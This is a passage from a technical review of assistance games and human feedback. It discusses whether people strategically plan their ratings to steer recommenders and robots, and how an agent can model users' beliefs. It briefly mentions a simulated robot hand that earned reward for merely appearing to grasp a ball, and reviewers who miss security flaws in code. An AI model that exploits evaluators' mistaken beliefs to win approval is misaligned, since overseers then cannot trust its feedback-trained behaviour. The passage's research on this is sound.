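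The calculation is hard because a planner that doesn't know θ has to choose a rule that gives the human an action for every possible goal. With three actions and six recipes there are 3⁶ = 729 such rules, and the planner must combine each with three robot actions. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) removes the need to search through these rules. The human knows θ, so once the planner has a candidate plan for the robot, it can calculate her best reply for each goal directly. It then has to search only the three robot actions. The standard method took 395 seconds with three recipes and ran out of memory with four, while the new method solved six in 0.3 seconds. The new method also works for softmax humans and for any other human whose choices depend on Q.

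People have far more possible goals than six recipes. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistance game in Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses as goals. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to do almost nothing, because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong. The AssistanceZero algorithm trains a neural network to predict both the house and the human's next action, then searches through possible continuations before it acts. With a simulated human, it built 26% of the house and reduced the number of actions the human took from 245 to 179.

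The assistant also helped real people finish with fewer actions than they needed alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate an expert helper and 4.0 for the human expert. When someone removed a misplaced block, the assistant often removed others with the same mistake.

Laidlaw and colleagues got to this scale partly by not searching for an equilibrium. They recorded five people over 18 building sessions, trained a model to imitate them, added some planning, and held this human model fixed while they trained the assistant. An experienced player helped in half of the sessions, so the model may include some of the ways people adapt to a helper, but it doesn't include how they would act after getting to know this assistant.

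Lazarski and Fernández Fisac keep the equilibrium but restrict the class of games. They prove that in some games one round of best responses is enough. In that round, the planning human responds to the literal robot, and the planning robot responds to her. In their block-building example, the human's planned move differs between the two shapes, so it can reveal the goal immediately and further rounds add nothing. For a film recommender, one round is not enough in general, because one click on "like" or "dislike" can fully distinguish at most two goals.

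### Agreeing on what a signal means

An equilibrium requires both sides to interpret the signals in the same way, and there are often several ways that work. Fisac and colleagues give the example of a human with a blue button and a red button who wants a robot to fetch a blue or a red object. Pressing the blue button for the blue object works perfectly, but so does pressing it for the red object if both sides expect that. The human and robot fail only if they follow different conventions.

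The two-item example has the same problem. In one equilibrium, a "yes" to item 1 makes the agent 98% sure that the human prefers item 1. In another, the same "yes" makes it 98% sure that she prefers item 2, and because she knows this, she says "yes" when she wants item 2. In a third, she answers at random and the agent ignores her.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their optimal pair of strategies is the best the players could do if they coordinated perfectly before the human learned θ, and they call programming both players in this way "clearly infeasible in reality". Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi add that an equilibrium doesn't specify how to respond to someone who isn't following it, such as a new user, which is one reason they prefer explicit beliefs about the other player despite the drawbacks. *Sequential Cooperative Bayesian Inference* (2020), which extends the recursion to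 a series of signals, likewise assumes that both sides know the learner's starting beliefs.

One reply is that people are good at finding the obvious convention. Fisac and colleagues appeal to *focal points*, solutions that stand out to everyone without discussion, such as using blue to mean blue. Starting with a literal player and building up the reasoning from there has a similar effect. In the two-item example, a human who starts by expecting "yes" to bring more of item 1 ends up at the natural convention.

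That works as long as both sides start from the same literal agent. A customer who has used a shop that hides products after she likes them might expect "yes" to make item 1 less likely. The same rounds of reasoning would lead her to the reversed convention, while an agent that started from the usual assumption would reach the natural one. Each would be about 98% reliable under its own convention, but the agent would nearly always misinterpret her.

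Lazarski and Fernández Fisac defend robots that expect planning on different grounds. They argue that such a robot responds more strongly to what the human does, and so gives her more control, even if its model of her is inaccurate. Their literal robot built the wrong shape wherever she put her block, so she could not correct it. A stronger response helps a person who can predict it, but it can lead to a bigger mistake if she places a block without thinking about the robot. Milli and Dragan rank a pedagogic robot with a literal human as the worst of their four pairings.

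The players could also learn a convention by working together. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a human and an assistant who start without a shared language and play many rounds. The human's preferences may change between rounds. She repeatedly computes a good pair of strategies, one for each player, and plays her own, changing it rarely enough for the assistant to adapt. The assistant learns from the rewards how to respond to each of her actions.

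Over time, the players are guaranteed an average reward of at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false. The players learn faster if they agree in advance on a code that translates sequences of human actions into strategies for the assistant. Their total shortfall from the 63% benchmark then grows like the square root of the number of rounds T, instead of T to the power of ¾. Over 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants, the shortfall is 100 instead of 1,000.

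The result shows that the human and the assistant don't need to start with a convention, but the human has to run an algorithm of her own, which is a lot to expect. The assistant also sees the true reward after every round, whereas a film recommender sees only the click. If the recommender has the convention backwards, it may never get the evidence it needs to correct the mistake.

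## Do people plan their feedback around the agent's response?

All the models of planned feedback assume that a user chooses her clicks with the recommender's response in mind. If she doesn't, she has no convention for the recommender to misread. Researchers can test this assumption by changing what people believe about an agent, or what they stand to gain from its later actions, while keeping the items the same. If people's feedback then changes, they are doing more than evaluating the items.

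Cen and colleagues base their test on the difference between naive users, who consider only the current item, and strategic users, who look ahead. Only a strategic user's behaviour depends on what she believes about the algorithm and how many more recommendations she expects. For example, a strategic user might enjoy a cat video but not want a page full of them. If she thinks the platform tracks viewing time, she stops watching early. If she thinks it tracks only likes, she watches to the end and doesn't click "like".

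A change in feedback is not enough to prove planning, because people might change their feedback just because they were told an AI is learning from them, without working out the consequences. The change should also help them get what they want. Ho and colleagues' experiments with the dog on the path mostly couldn't show whether people planned their feedback, since honest and planned feedback would have looked alike.

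### False answers to an optimiser

Colella and colleagues tested whether people planned their answers in a game where it was easy to answer honestly. Each of 21 participants saw a curve on a screen and helped an optimiser, which had no access to the curve, find its highest point. The optimiser chose a position on the horizontal axis, the participant moved a cursor up or down to report the curve's height there, and the optimiser chose its next position. The on-screen instructions were only to report the curve's height, but the screen also displayed a score from 0 to 100 for the highest point found so far.

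The optimiser estimates the whole curve from the reported heights, along with its uncertainty at each position. It then asks about the position where the sum of the estimate and the uncertainty is highest. In one of the paper's examples, the optimiser places the peak near a minor hill after an honest third answer. A falsely high answer at the same position makes it explore an empty region further left.

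Each participant answered 200 questions, first in rounds of ten and then in rounds of five. As a baseline, the researchers ran the optimiser on its own, on the same curves and from the same starting positions. The participants scored higher than the baseline (p < 0.001), and their scores rose faster from one question to the next (p = 0.031). All but two participants beat the baseline.

Their answers differed from the true height by an average of 19.7, on a scale where 100 is the most the screen allowed. Colella and colleagues count any difference as steering, so this figure includes slips of the hand, and they don't report how accurately people could mark the line when they tried. But the line and the cursor were both in view, so few people would accidentally miss by that much. The standard deviation was larger than the average, at 26.1, and the distribution had a long upper tail. This suggests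 many small differences, some of them probably slips, and a minority of very large ones that were unlikely to be accidents.

Misunderstanding explains some of it. Of the two people who did worse than the baseline, one reported not understanding the task and the other sometimes answered randomly to see how the system behaved. Even if these two had missed by 60 points on average, the other 19 would still have missed by about 15 on average. Errors also can't easily explain the higher scores, because random mistakes would usually mislead the optimiser.

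A bigger problem is that participants could have helped by playing "hot or cold", giving high answers near the peak and low ones elsewhere. Such answers are false but useful, and they depend only on the position and the goal, so participants could give them without any idea of how the optimiser learns. To rule this out, researchers would have to check whether people answer differently at the same position when the optimiser's estimate is different.

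Knowing the method made less difference than one would expect if the participants were planning. Nine participants reported good knowledge of Gaussian processes, the statistical technique behind the optimiser, and twelve reported poor knowledge. The two groups' overall scores did not differ detectably, although the knowledgeable group improved slightly faster within each round (p = 0.042). This comparison does not fully support the paper's abstract, which credits the gain to users who understand the optimisation. The less knowledgeable group may have learned enough from the practice rounds, and 18 of the 21 participants had a background in computing, technology or engineering.

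### Likes on a music player

Cen and colleagues' experiment comes closer to the ideal test because they randomly varied people's beliefs and stakes. They recruited 750 people and analysed 657, after removing those with technical problems, failed attention checks or extreme behaviour. Each person used a custom music player for two five-minute sessions. The player chose songs at random from the charts of 16 genres, and people's clicks did not affect which song came next.

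The researchers told half the participants that an algorithm would learn their tastes and recommend music to them at the end. They told the other half that the study would measure what the general population likes. Before the second session, they told some people that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to how long they spent on each song. A third group got no new information.

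| What the researchers told people | Compared with | Change in likes and dislikes per person |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm pays more attention to likes and dislikes | No new information | +2.9 |
| The algorithm pays more attention to listening time | No new information | −3.0 |
| You will receive personal recommendations | We are studying general tastes | +3.6 |

People who heard about likes rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for people who heard about listening time. The paper's abstract reports a 1.9-fold difference, although these averages give about 1.8. People who expected recommendations also skipped three more songs within the first five seconds and spent less time on each song. Cen and colleagues suggest that these listeners gave up some immediate enjoyment to get through more songs and teach the algorithm more.

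The participants might just have been doing what they thought the researchers wanted. Cen and colleagues reply that each person read only one description of the study's purpose, so people who expected recommendations couldn't have known that others didn't. These people also made 6.9 more clicks on controls such as "pause" and "back", which the instructions never mentioned. The promise of recommendations led to 5.6 more quick skips among people under 35 but only 1.3 more among older people, which a general wish to please wouldn't explain.

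This defence works well for the promise of recommendations and less well for the information about the algorithm. Cen and colleagues point out that people who heard about listening time used fewer likes, even though their instructions didn't mention likes. But a helpful participant concentrating on listening time might forget about the buttons.

One result does not fit the planning model well. If people use likes to get better recommendations, then learning that likes matter should change their behavior more when they expect recommendations. Cen and colleagues found no strong evidence of this. People adjusted their clicks to the algorithm even when the researchers promised them nothing in return. The researchers suggest that people may have brought this habit from real music services. Or people may have wanted the algorithm to understand them, much as they would speak louder to someone who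 is hard of hearing. That would require them to model the algorithm, but not to plan around what it will do next.

The experiment also counted ratings without checking whether they matched people's opinions. Someone who rates more songs because ratings matter may still rate each one honestly. Her extra ratings violate the passive reading, but they do much less damage than a "like" for a song she hates.

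In the survey afterwards, participants did report giving false ratings. One hated a Blink-182 song that came up during the study but gave it a thumbs up to hear similar bands, which is a real-life case of the *Hobbit* click. Others withheld likes from songs they enjoyed so that their feeds wouldn't fill up with the same thing, and some used private browsing or separate accounts to keep an algorithm from learning at all.

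About 47% of participants described planning of this kind on the services they normally use, 28% said they didn't plan, and the remaining answers were unclear. These figures are rough because Cen and colleagues had ChatGPT classify the answers in ten separate sessions, and the 47% has a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. The question was also leading, since it gave the example of a thumbs up meant to get Spotify to play similar songs.

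### Turning down money to train an AI

People's beliefs about an agent can change their feedback even when a plan would recommend the opposite. In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and neither gets anything if the other rejects the split. In the first experiment, 213 people responded to offers of $1 to $6 out of $10. The researchers told about half of them that their choices would train an AI they would meet in a later session. This group rejected more of the unfair offers ($3 or less) than the other participants did (p = 0.01), but responded similarly to fair offers.

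Participants could earn more overall by rejecting unfair offers. They received 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round, so turning down $2 cost them ten cents if that round was chosen. The later session would pay 15%, so if the AI learned to offer $5 instead of $2, they would earn 45 cents more in the round that counted. But in a second experiment, people also rejected more unfair offers when only other participants would meet the AI. They may have wanted it to treat others fairly, or they may not have calculated the payoff.

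In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) tried to separate these explanations by reversing the incentive. Participants' responses to offers would teach the AI how to respond to their own proposals in a later session. A participant who wanted the most money should accept unfair offers, because she would be paid now and could make unfair proposals to a more accepting AI later. People rejected the unfair offers anyway, and the researchers conclude that participants relied more on intuition than on deliberation. But someone who planned to teach the AI fairness would also reject unfair offers, so the result is good evidence that people weren't planning to maximize their earnings, but weaker evidence that they weren't planning at all.

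People can also keep up the changed behaviour after the reason for it has gone. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five studies in which people changed their choices to instil routines in AI. In *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, a WashU news article about the work, Kool says that the change continued "even when it was not called for anymore" and that participants "may not really be thinking about the future consequences". An agent that expects people to plan their feedback could mistake such a habit for a new plan.

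### Rewards for the next action

In much earlier experiments, people training robots were already using rewards to influence what the robot did next. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, asked 18 people to teach Sophie, a simulated robot, to bake a cake. Sophie learned by trial and error from rewards between −1 and 1, which people gave with the mouse. They could click on an object to show that a reward was about it. The instructions described the rewards as feedback and said that people could not tell Sophie what to do.

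Many people still tried to tell Sophie what to do next. When she faced the shelf, 15 of the 18 rewarded the empty bowl or the empty baking tray on it. Leaving either one there was not a step in baking a cake, so the reward only made sense as a request to pick it up. Eight people gave fewer than half of their object rewards for the object Sophie had last used. In interviews, many said they had meant to point out what she should use next.

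The algorithm ignored which object people clicked on and treated every reward as a judgment of the whole situation. A reward for the empty bowl could therefore strengthen whatever Sophie had just done, such as turning to face the shelf. Even a passive agent could handle these rewards better if it knew they referred to the next action. The participants were looking ahead, but only to indicate what Sophie should do next. Their rewards don't show that they predicted how Sophie's learning would change her behaviour, or that they would have praised a bad action to get a good one later.

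In *Teaching is a Process*, Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) asked how ordinary people would teach a robot if they weren't limited to giving rewards. They showed 34 people videos of two robots at early, middle and late stages of learning. One was a cleaning robot that had to avoid the furniture, and the other was an arm that had to push a box of medicine across a table. After each of the six videos, the participants wrote how they would help the robot learn the task better, which gave 204 answers.

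The researchers sorted the answers into triggers, objectives, signals and strategies, a framework they call TOSS. A trigger is something the robot does that prompts the person to step in, and an objective is what the person wants to change. The signal is how the person communicates this, for example through praise, correction, demonstration or information about the room. The strategy is their overall approach to teaching.

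Some triggers for feedback depend on more than the action itself. People judged the robot partly by the task and partly by its own earlier or expected progress. This fits MacGlashan and colleagues' finding that people with different dogs rate the same step differently. Some people also chose to give no signal, either to let the robot learn independently or to see whether it had finished learning. Such a person would stay silent after both good and bad actions, so an agent that assumes silence has a fixed meaning would learn the wrong lesson.

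The study can't show whether people adapt their feedback to a robot's response, because the robots in the videos didn't respond to participants. Hilpert and colleagues deliberately left out interaction because they argue that teachers in live experiments have to compensate for the robot's flaws, which hides how they would prefer to teach. The study instead records how participants said they would teach. Many of their ideas could not be expressed with a yes-or-no button, and some participants wanted to give the robot new sensors or rearrange the furniture.

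### What is known about chatbots

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have directly measured whether chatbot users shape their ratings or corrections to steer later answers. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) analyses theoretically what happens if the people who label training data misreport their preferences and what they might gain by it, but does not measure how often they do it.

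Conversation logs record what users do but contain much less information about why. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) examines two large collections of chats and finds that negative feedback is frequent in later turns while positive feedback is rare. In Sophie's kitchen, by contrast, about 70% of the rewards were positive. A plausible reason for the difference is that chatbot users complain because they still need a better answer, and have no reason to say anything once they get it. Such a complaint would be meant to influence the next answer, but it can also be an honest judgment of the last one.

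The closest available figure for how often people plan their feedback comes from ChatGPT's memory, which stores facts about a user for later conversations. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) examines 7,051 memory updates and finds that users directly commanded 4.64% of them. The system extracted the rest from conversations on its own, an imbalance that *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) also reports. The commands are clear attempts to shape later answers, but they are open requests and not disguised as opinions. The percentage is also a poor measure of how common planning is, because a user who casually mentions that she is a vegetarian may be hoping the chatbot will remember it.

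### When planning is likely

People have a reason to plan their feedback only if they expect to encounter the agent's later behaviour, so planning depends on repeated interaction. The later behaviour doesn't have to come soon. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) models users who care about what a platform will eventually show them but not about how long it takes. Under that assumption, a platform can't prevent planning just by waiting before it learns from new clicks. In practice, a delay would still make it harder for users to find out which clicks change what they see.

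Seeing the effects of their answers seems to make people much better at steering the optimiser. In the main experiment, Colella and colleagues displayed the optimiser's estimate, its uncertainty and all earlier answers. In a small pilot without these displays, people were much less able to steer. The researchers give no figures for the pilot, but the result makes sense, since a participant who can't see the estimate has to guess how a false answer will change it.

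Most feedback buttons on AI products show users even less. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), which includes tests with eBay users, finds that the tools often don't explain how giving feedback would benefit users. A promise that feedback will "help improve the model" gives them little to plan for. *Feedback by Design* (2026) compares ChatGPT with a version that helps users give feedback, and concludes that good feedback depends partly on whether people can see its impact. A chatbot that showed users the impact of their feedback would probably get more of it, and more of it might be planned.

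People also need a stake in the later output. In Cen and colleagues' experiment, people who used music services more than once a week gave 4.7 more likes and dislikes when promised recommendations, while the rest gave 1.5 more (p = 0.03 for the difference). Frequent listeners presumably had more to gain from good recommendations, although they may also have been more used to training such systems. The people who turned down money to train an AI for strangers may show that the stake doesn't have to be selfish.

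Finally, people must be able to learn to predict the agent. Nobody explained Sophie's algorithm to her teachers, but many noticed that she seemed to improve in sudden jumps, which is how that algorithm tends to look to an observer. They then gave more rewards as training went on. Many also stopped using the object rewards once these "did not seem to be working", and they were right that the object made no difference. The people who taught Ho and colleagues' reward-maximising dogs had the same kind of opportunity to learn, but mostly kept rewarding the steps that led the dog in circles. Their task was harder, because they had to work out that their own praise was causing the problem, rather than just notice that one kind of reward did nothing.

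## When the human's model of the agent is learned and may be wrong

A person using a film recommender isn't told its learning rule. She works out what her clicks do by watching which films come next, and she can be wrong. If she plans her clicks, she does so using her own model of the recommender. To infer her goal from those clicks, the recommender therefore needs to know her model of it, and its true learning rule helps only if she has understood that rule.

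### A "yes" that means the opposite

With one-step planning, the probability of a "yes" is σ(β · θ·(x̄_yes − x̄_no)), where x̄_yes and x̄_no are the average next items the human expects after each answer. Peltola and colleagues get these averages by simulating a passive agent. This works only if the human can predict such an agent.

In the two-item example, she expects item 1 to come next with probability 0.8 after a "yes" and 0.3 after a "no". Suppose she has the two figures the wrong way round. Thompson sampling is random, so this could happen through bad luck, if item 1 failed to come back the first few times she said "yes" to it. With β = 20 as before, her answers to item 1 now have these probabilities:

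| What she expects | "Yes" if she prefers item 1 | "Yes" if she prefers item 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A "yes" brings more of item 1 | 88% | 12% |
| A "yes" brings less of item 1 | 12% | 88% |

If she wants item 2 but has the effects reversed, she will probably say "yes" to item 1. An agent that uses the first row then becomes 88% sure that she wants item 1, and more than 99% sure after three such answers. A passive agent would make the same mistake but would be only 77% sure after three answers. The planning agent is more confident because it assumes that she chose each answer carefully, which she did, but using the wrong model of the agent.

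The arithmetic is the same as for the online shop that hides liked products, even though the shop's customer was right, because the formula contains only what the human expects.

Mistakes about the size of an effect do less damage than mistakes about its direction. If the human underestimates how much her answer matters, an agent that still treats her "yes" as 7.4 to 1 evidence updates too far, but in the right direction.

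### Different goals behind the same answers

One possible fix is to let the agent learn her beliefs together with her goal. Suppose it starts with a 10% chance that she has the effects reversed and even odds on the two goals. One "yes" to item 1 makes it 80% sure that she prefers item 1. More "yes" answers to item 1 can never make it more than 90% sure, because someone who prefers item 2 and has the effects reversed would give the same answers. The remaining 10% is the agent's initial probability that she has the effects reversed, which her answers can't change.

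The formula shows that her answers in this example depend only on the product β · δ · (θ₁ − θ₂), where δ is how much more likely she thinks item 1 becomes after a "yes" than after a "no". Reversing both her preference and her belief leaves the product unchanged, as does making her preference five times stronger and the expected effect five times weaker.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a much more general result. A *planner*, in the paper's terms, is whatever turns a person's reward function into behaviour, including her reasoning, biases and false beliefs. For any observed behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour, because a planner could ignore the reward and always produce the observed behaviour. More observation wouldn't help, since the theorem already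 assumes the agent knows exactly what the person does in every state.

Reversed inference is a special case. If planner p and reward R produce some behaviour, then so do −R and a planner that responds to every reward as p would respond to its negative. A person who wants fantasy films and pursues them sensibly behaves just like one who hates them and pursues what she hates. A user who is mistaken about the "like" button can fit the second description without any strange psychology.

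Preferring simple explanations doesn't rule these explanations out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Negating both makes the program hardly any longer, so the sensible explanation is hardly simpler than the negated one. Some of the shortest programs are also useless. In one, the person wants nothing and simply behaves as she does. In another, she is rewarded for taking exactly the actions she takes. They argue, without a formal proof, that a realistic account of human biases would be longer than either.

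They conclude that the agent needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how rational they are, which it can't get from observation alone. The agent can still infer a lot, because the softmax planning model already rules out most of these strange planners. The main remaining uncertainty is what the human believes about the agent. A recommender also has a log of what happened after each of her clicks. It could reasonably assume that her beliefs reflect that experience, and treat a reversed belief as likely only if something in the log might have misled her.

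### Inferring beliefs from tasks with known goals

If the agent knows the human's goal, it can infer the human's beliefs from their actions. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) does this for people who misunderstand the machine they are controlling. The method estimates what a user thinks her actions do by observing her on tasks with known rewards, then uses that estimate to interpret her actions when her goal is unknown.

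The difficulty is that the data show what the user did and what happened, but not what she expected to happen. Reddy and colleagues connect her expectations to her actions through a softened version of the action value:

Q(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γ · V(s′) ], with V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a))

E averages over the next states s′ that the user expects under her *internal dynamics* T, not the real dynamics. She chooses actions by the softmax rule with β = 1. The algorithm, *inverse soft Q-learning*, searches for the T and Q-values that make her observed actions most probable, with a penalty wherever the Q-values violate the equation above. Each task has its own Q-values because its rewards differ, but all tasks share one T.

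Knowing a user's goal is not quite enough to infer what she expects each button to do. If she tries to reach only one target, anything she does is consistent with her expecting every button to take her straight there. With several targets, that explanation fails, because the same button can't lead to all of them. Reddy and colleagues also try assuming that each of her actions is a mistaken attempt at some real action, so that she never expects anything physically impossible.

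They tested the method on simulated users in a seven-by-seven grid whose buttons did not do what the users believed. In one version the mix-up was the same everywhere, so "left" might always move the user down. In the other it varied from square to square. The algorithm recovered the users' beliefs more accurately as the number of targets grew, and the consistent mix-up was much easier to learn. Assuming that each button press was an attempt at one of the real actions helped when the mix-up was consistent and had mixed effects when it varied.

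Ordinary IRL learned the wrong rewards from users who were mistaken in a consistent way, but recovered accurate rewards once it used the estimated beliefs. A rival method that learned rewards and beliefs at the same time did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first. This is what one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's result.

The same approach could reveal that a user has the effect of the "like" button reversed. Before trying to infer what she wants, the recommender could ask her to make it show item 1. Suppose it initially assigns a 10% probability to her having the effects reversed. If she says "no" to item 1, that probability rises to 45%, and a second "no" raises it to 86%. These answers would not help detect the reversal if the recommender didn't know what she was trying to get.

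Reddy and colleagues also ran a study with 12 people who played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The landing site had nine possible locations, which gave the algorithm nine tasks with known goals. Players often crashed, as though they underestimated gravity. The algorithm found that their actions would have made more sense in a slower version of the game. For each key press, an assistant then inferred where the player expected the craft to go and fired whichever thruster would come closest to that result in the real game.

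With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less often (both p < 0.0001). Their agreement that their intended actions were carried out rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. It is less clear whether the algorithm found their true beliefs, because nobody could check them. The assistant also reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, which would help anyone with slow reactions, even someone who understood gravity perfectly.

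Applying this method to a learning agent instead of a spacecraft would be hard. The internal models for tasks with continuous motion had at most seven parameters, while a person's idea of how a recommender learns could take many forms. Reddy and colleagues also assume that the user's beliefs stay fixed, which they consider reasonable for someone who has practised with a machine and still finds it confusing. But a person teaching an agent keeps seeing how it responds and may revise her beliefs about it partway through.

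### Beliefs about what the agent has done

A human can also be wrong about what the agent has just done. In a well-known case, people trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball by watching videos of it and giving rewards. Sometimes they rewarded the hand when it was only in front of the ball, because it looked like a grasp. An agent that accounted for this mistake could treat the reward as a reward for grasping.

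Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, work out when this correction is possible. They describe behaviour by a list of features, each weighted by how much the human values it. The true value of the behaviour is the weighted sum of the features it has, and the human's feedback is the weighted sum of the features she *believes* it has.

In one of their examples, a person evaluating computer code fails to notice a security flaw. Suppose she scores the code 2 because she believes it is valid and sees nothing else to comment on. If she never notices a flaw in any code, the weight she gives to flaws doesn't affect her scores. The agent could conclude that she likes security flaws, and nothing in the data would contradict it.

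Suppose she also reviews a second piece of valid code, notices its flaw, and scores it at −3. An agent that knows what she saw in each case can subtract one score from the other and conclude that a flaw is worth −5 to her. It can then infer that the first piece of code, which she scored at 2, is worth −3 by her own standards. Her mistaken score is still useful because it shows how much she values valid code. Lang and Forré call a model of her beliefs *complete* when her feedback determines the true value of every possible behaviour in this way.

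In practice, nobody can list all the features a person has in mind. The paper proves that a rougher model can still work if it is complete and if it is flexible enough to represent every combination of values and feedback that the true model allows. However, the rougher model leaves at least as much ambiguity as the true one. The paper suggests building such a model from the internal representations of large AI models, but it is theoretical and does not test the idea.

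This approach would not be enough to interpret the *Hobbit* click. The woman knows which film the recommender suggested, so the recommender needs to model what she believes it will do with her answer. In other settings, the agent may need to model both kinds of belief. For example, a programmer who corrects a coding assistant might misunderstand the code it wrote and also misjudge what it will learn from her correction.

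### Asking people what they think the robot is learning

Researchers can also ask people directly. In *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) interviewed nine people who were watching a reinforcement learning agent cross a frozen lake. The researchers sorted their comments into four themes: the agent's goals, its knowledge, how it made decisions and how it learned. They then showed 34 people the videos of the cleaning robot and the robot arm that they also used for the TOSS framework. After each of the six videos, participants answered one question on each theme, giving 816 answers in total.

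People judged progress fairly well. They thought the cleaning robot was learning faster at first and the arm faster later, which matched the rewards the robots were collecting. Their explanations were less accurate. One person thought the cleaning robot had divided the room into four quadrants and worked through them from right to left, but the robot had built up a table of values for each action in each square by trial and error. In the interviews, someone thought the agent was trying to reach the exit as safely as possible, although its reward didn't include safety. Only eight of the 34 people explicitly mentioned machine learning or reinforcement learning in their answers, even though everyone had read an introduction to it.

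Hilpert and colleagues present the second study as confirming the four themes, but they asked about each theme by name, so the answers were bound to fit. The study is more useful as a list of mistakes a designer should expect. It doesn't provide predictions of how the robot would respond to feedback, which a planning model needs most. To get them, researchers could stop the video and ask what the robot will do next if it hears "yes" and if it hears "no". The answers would be direct estimates of x̄_yes and x̄_no.

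People may find it harder to predict how an agent's ability will change than to judge that ability. Ho and colleagues' participants judged the dog's ability much better than its recent improvement, and someone who plans her feedback needs to predict such changes.

### Showing the human what the agent knows

An agent can also try to correct the human's model. The people who helped Colella and colleagues' optimiser could barely steer it when they couldn't see its estimate, so even a simple display may help. In *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2019), people taught a learner by demonstration to sort objects into three bins. Objects in an inner ring belonged in the nearest bin, and those in an outer ring belonged in the bin with the same shape. Each time the teacher picked up an object, the learner indicated which bin it predicted the object should go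 in.

The researchers tested this online with 87 people and a virtual learner, which moved towards the bin it had in mind. They gave different people learners with different problems:

| The learner at the start | Teachers' estimate of what it knew | What it learned |
|---|---|---|
| No particular expectation | More accurate for both rules | No difference |
| Strongly expected the nearest bin | No detectable change | Improved |
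| Could not represent shape | More accurate for the shape rule | Got worse |

In the second case, the display led teachers to give more examples from the outer ring, which the learner needed. In the third, they also gave more of these examples, but no number of them could teach the learner a rule about shapes. The teachers did come away with a better idea of what the learner couldn't do. Everyone taught first without the display and then with it, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

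Huang and colleagues then tested the idea on a real robot that turned its head towards the bin it expected. They deliberately didn't explain the head movement to the 17 participants. Nine realised that the gaze reflected what the robot believed about the sorting rule, and they taught it better. There was no such improvement among the other eight, who thought the robot was nodding or looking at where the object had come from. People can misunderstand a signal meant to correct their model of the robot, so it is safer to explain the signal first.

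Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026), in *What Do You Think I Think?*, gave the learner a model of what the teacher thinks the learner knows, a kind of reasoning psychologists call *second-order theory of mind*. The teacher sorts cards into two bins by a secret rule, such as red in bin 1, blue in bin 2 and green in either. Many teachers would keep placing red and blue cards because these look like good examples of the rule. But the learner may still suspect that the rule involves shape, and only other cards would eliminate that possibility.

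The learner keeps several models of the teacher, with and without biases of this sort, and gives more weight to those that predict the cards she places. It uses the I-POMDP framework only to track these nested beliefs, not to plan, which avoids the part of the calculation that takes the most compute. When the learner detects that the teacher probably has a false idea of what it knows, it makes an *understanding statement*. For example, it might say that she seems to want it to know the rule is about shape, but that the rule could still be about how the shapes are filled.

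In a study with 30 people, teachers chose more informative cards after this learner's understanding statements than after a second pair of ordinary remarks about its uncertainty. Teachers also needed fewer cards than with one of the two comparison learners, although the overall test across all three was not statistically significant (p < 0.082). Sessions were not detectably shorter, and teachers were no more confident that the learner had understood. They rated its remarks as more useful, yet many wrote that they couldn't tell the learners apart. Callaghan and colleagues partly blame the task, which was simple enough for people to find a good strategy whichever learner they taught.

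### Drift when several people teach

Even a perfect model of the agent can become outdated if the agent learns while the teacher is away. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, 2027; released August 2026) calls the resulting gap *teacher-model drift*. Suppose two family members are teaching a robot to set the table. On Monday, one teaches it about cutlery, and on Thursday, the other corrects where it puts the mug. When the first returns, she wastes a lesson on the mug because she doesn't know that the robot has already learned where it goes.

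The teacher in this paper chooses two arrangements, shows them to the robot and says which is better. The robot represents her goal as a list of d weights, one for each feature, and each comparison rules out every list that would favour the wrong arrangement. A comparison that rules out half of the remaining lists gives one bit of information, and one that rules out three quarters gives two. A robot that chooses its own questions gains at most one bit per answer on average, because it doesn't know the answer in advance. The teacher does, so she can choose pairs that rule out more lists.

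But she judges what a pair will rule out from her model of the robot. If that model is out of date, some of those possibilities have already gone. Mirenzi and Admoni measure drift by comparing the possibilities she thinks remain with those that really do:

drift = log₂(share left in her model / share left for the robot)

Their *drift ledger* tracks how each event changes this number. A pair she doesn't see adds its full value in bits. One of her own pairs adds what the robot really gained and subtracts what she thought it gained. A statement from the robot about what it knows subtracts whatever it removes from her model. Here is an example that starts when she and the robot agree:

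| Event | Share left for the robot | Share left in her model | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 0 bits |
| Someone else teaches a pair | 1/4 | 1 | 2 bits |
| She teaches a pair | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1 bit |
| The robot tells her what it knows | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 bits |

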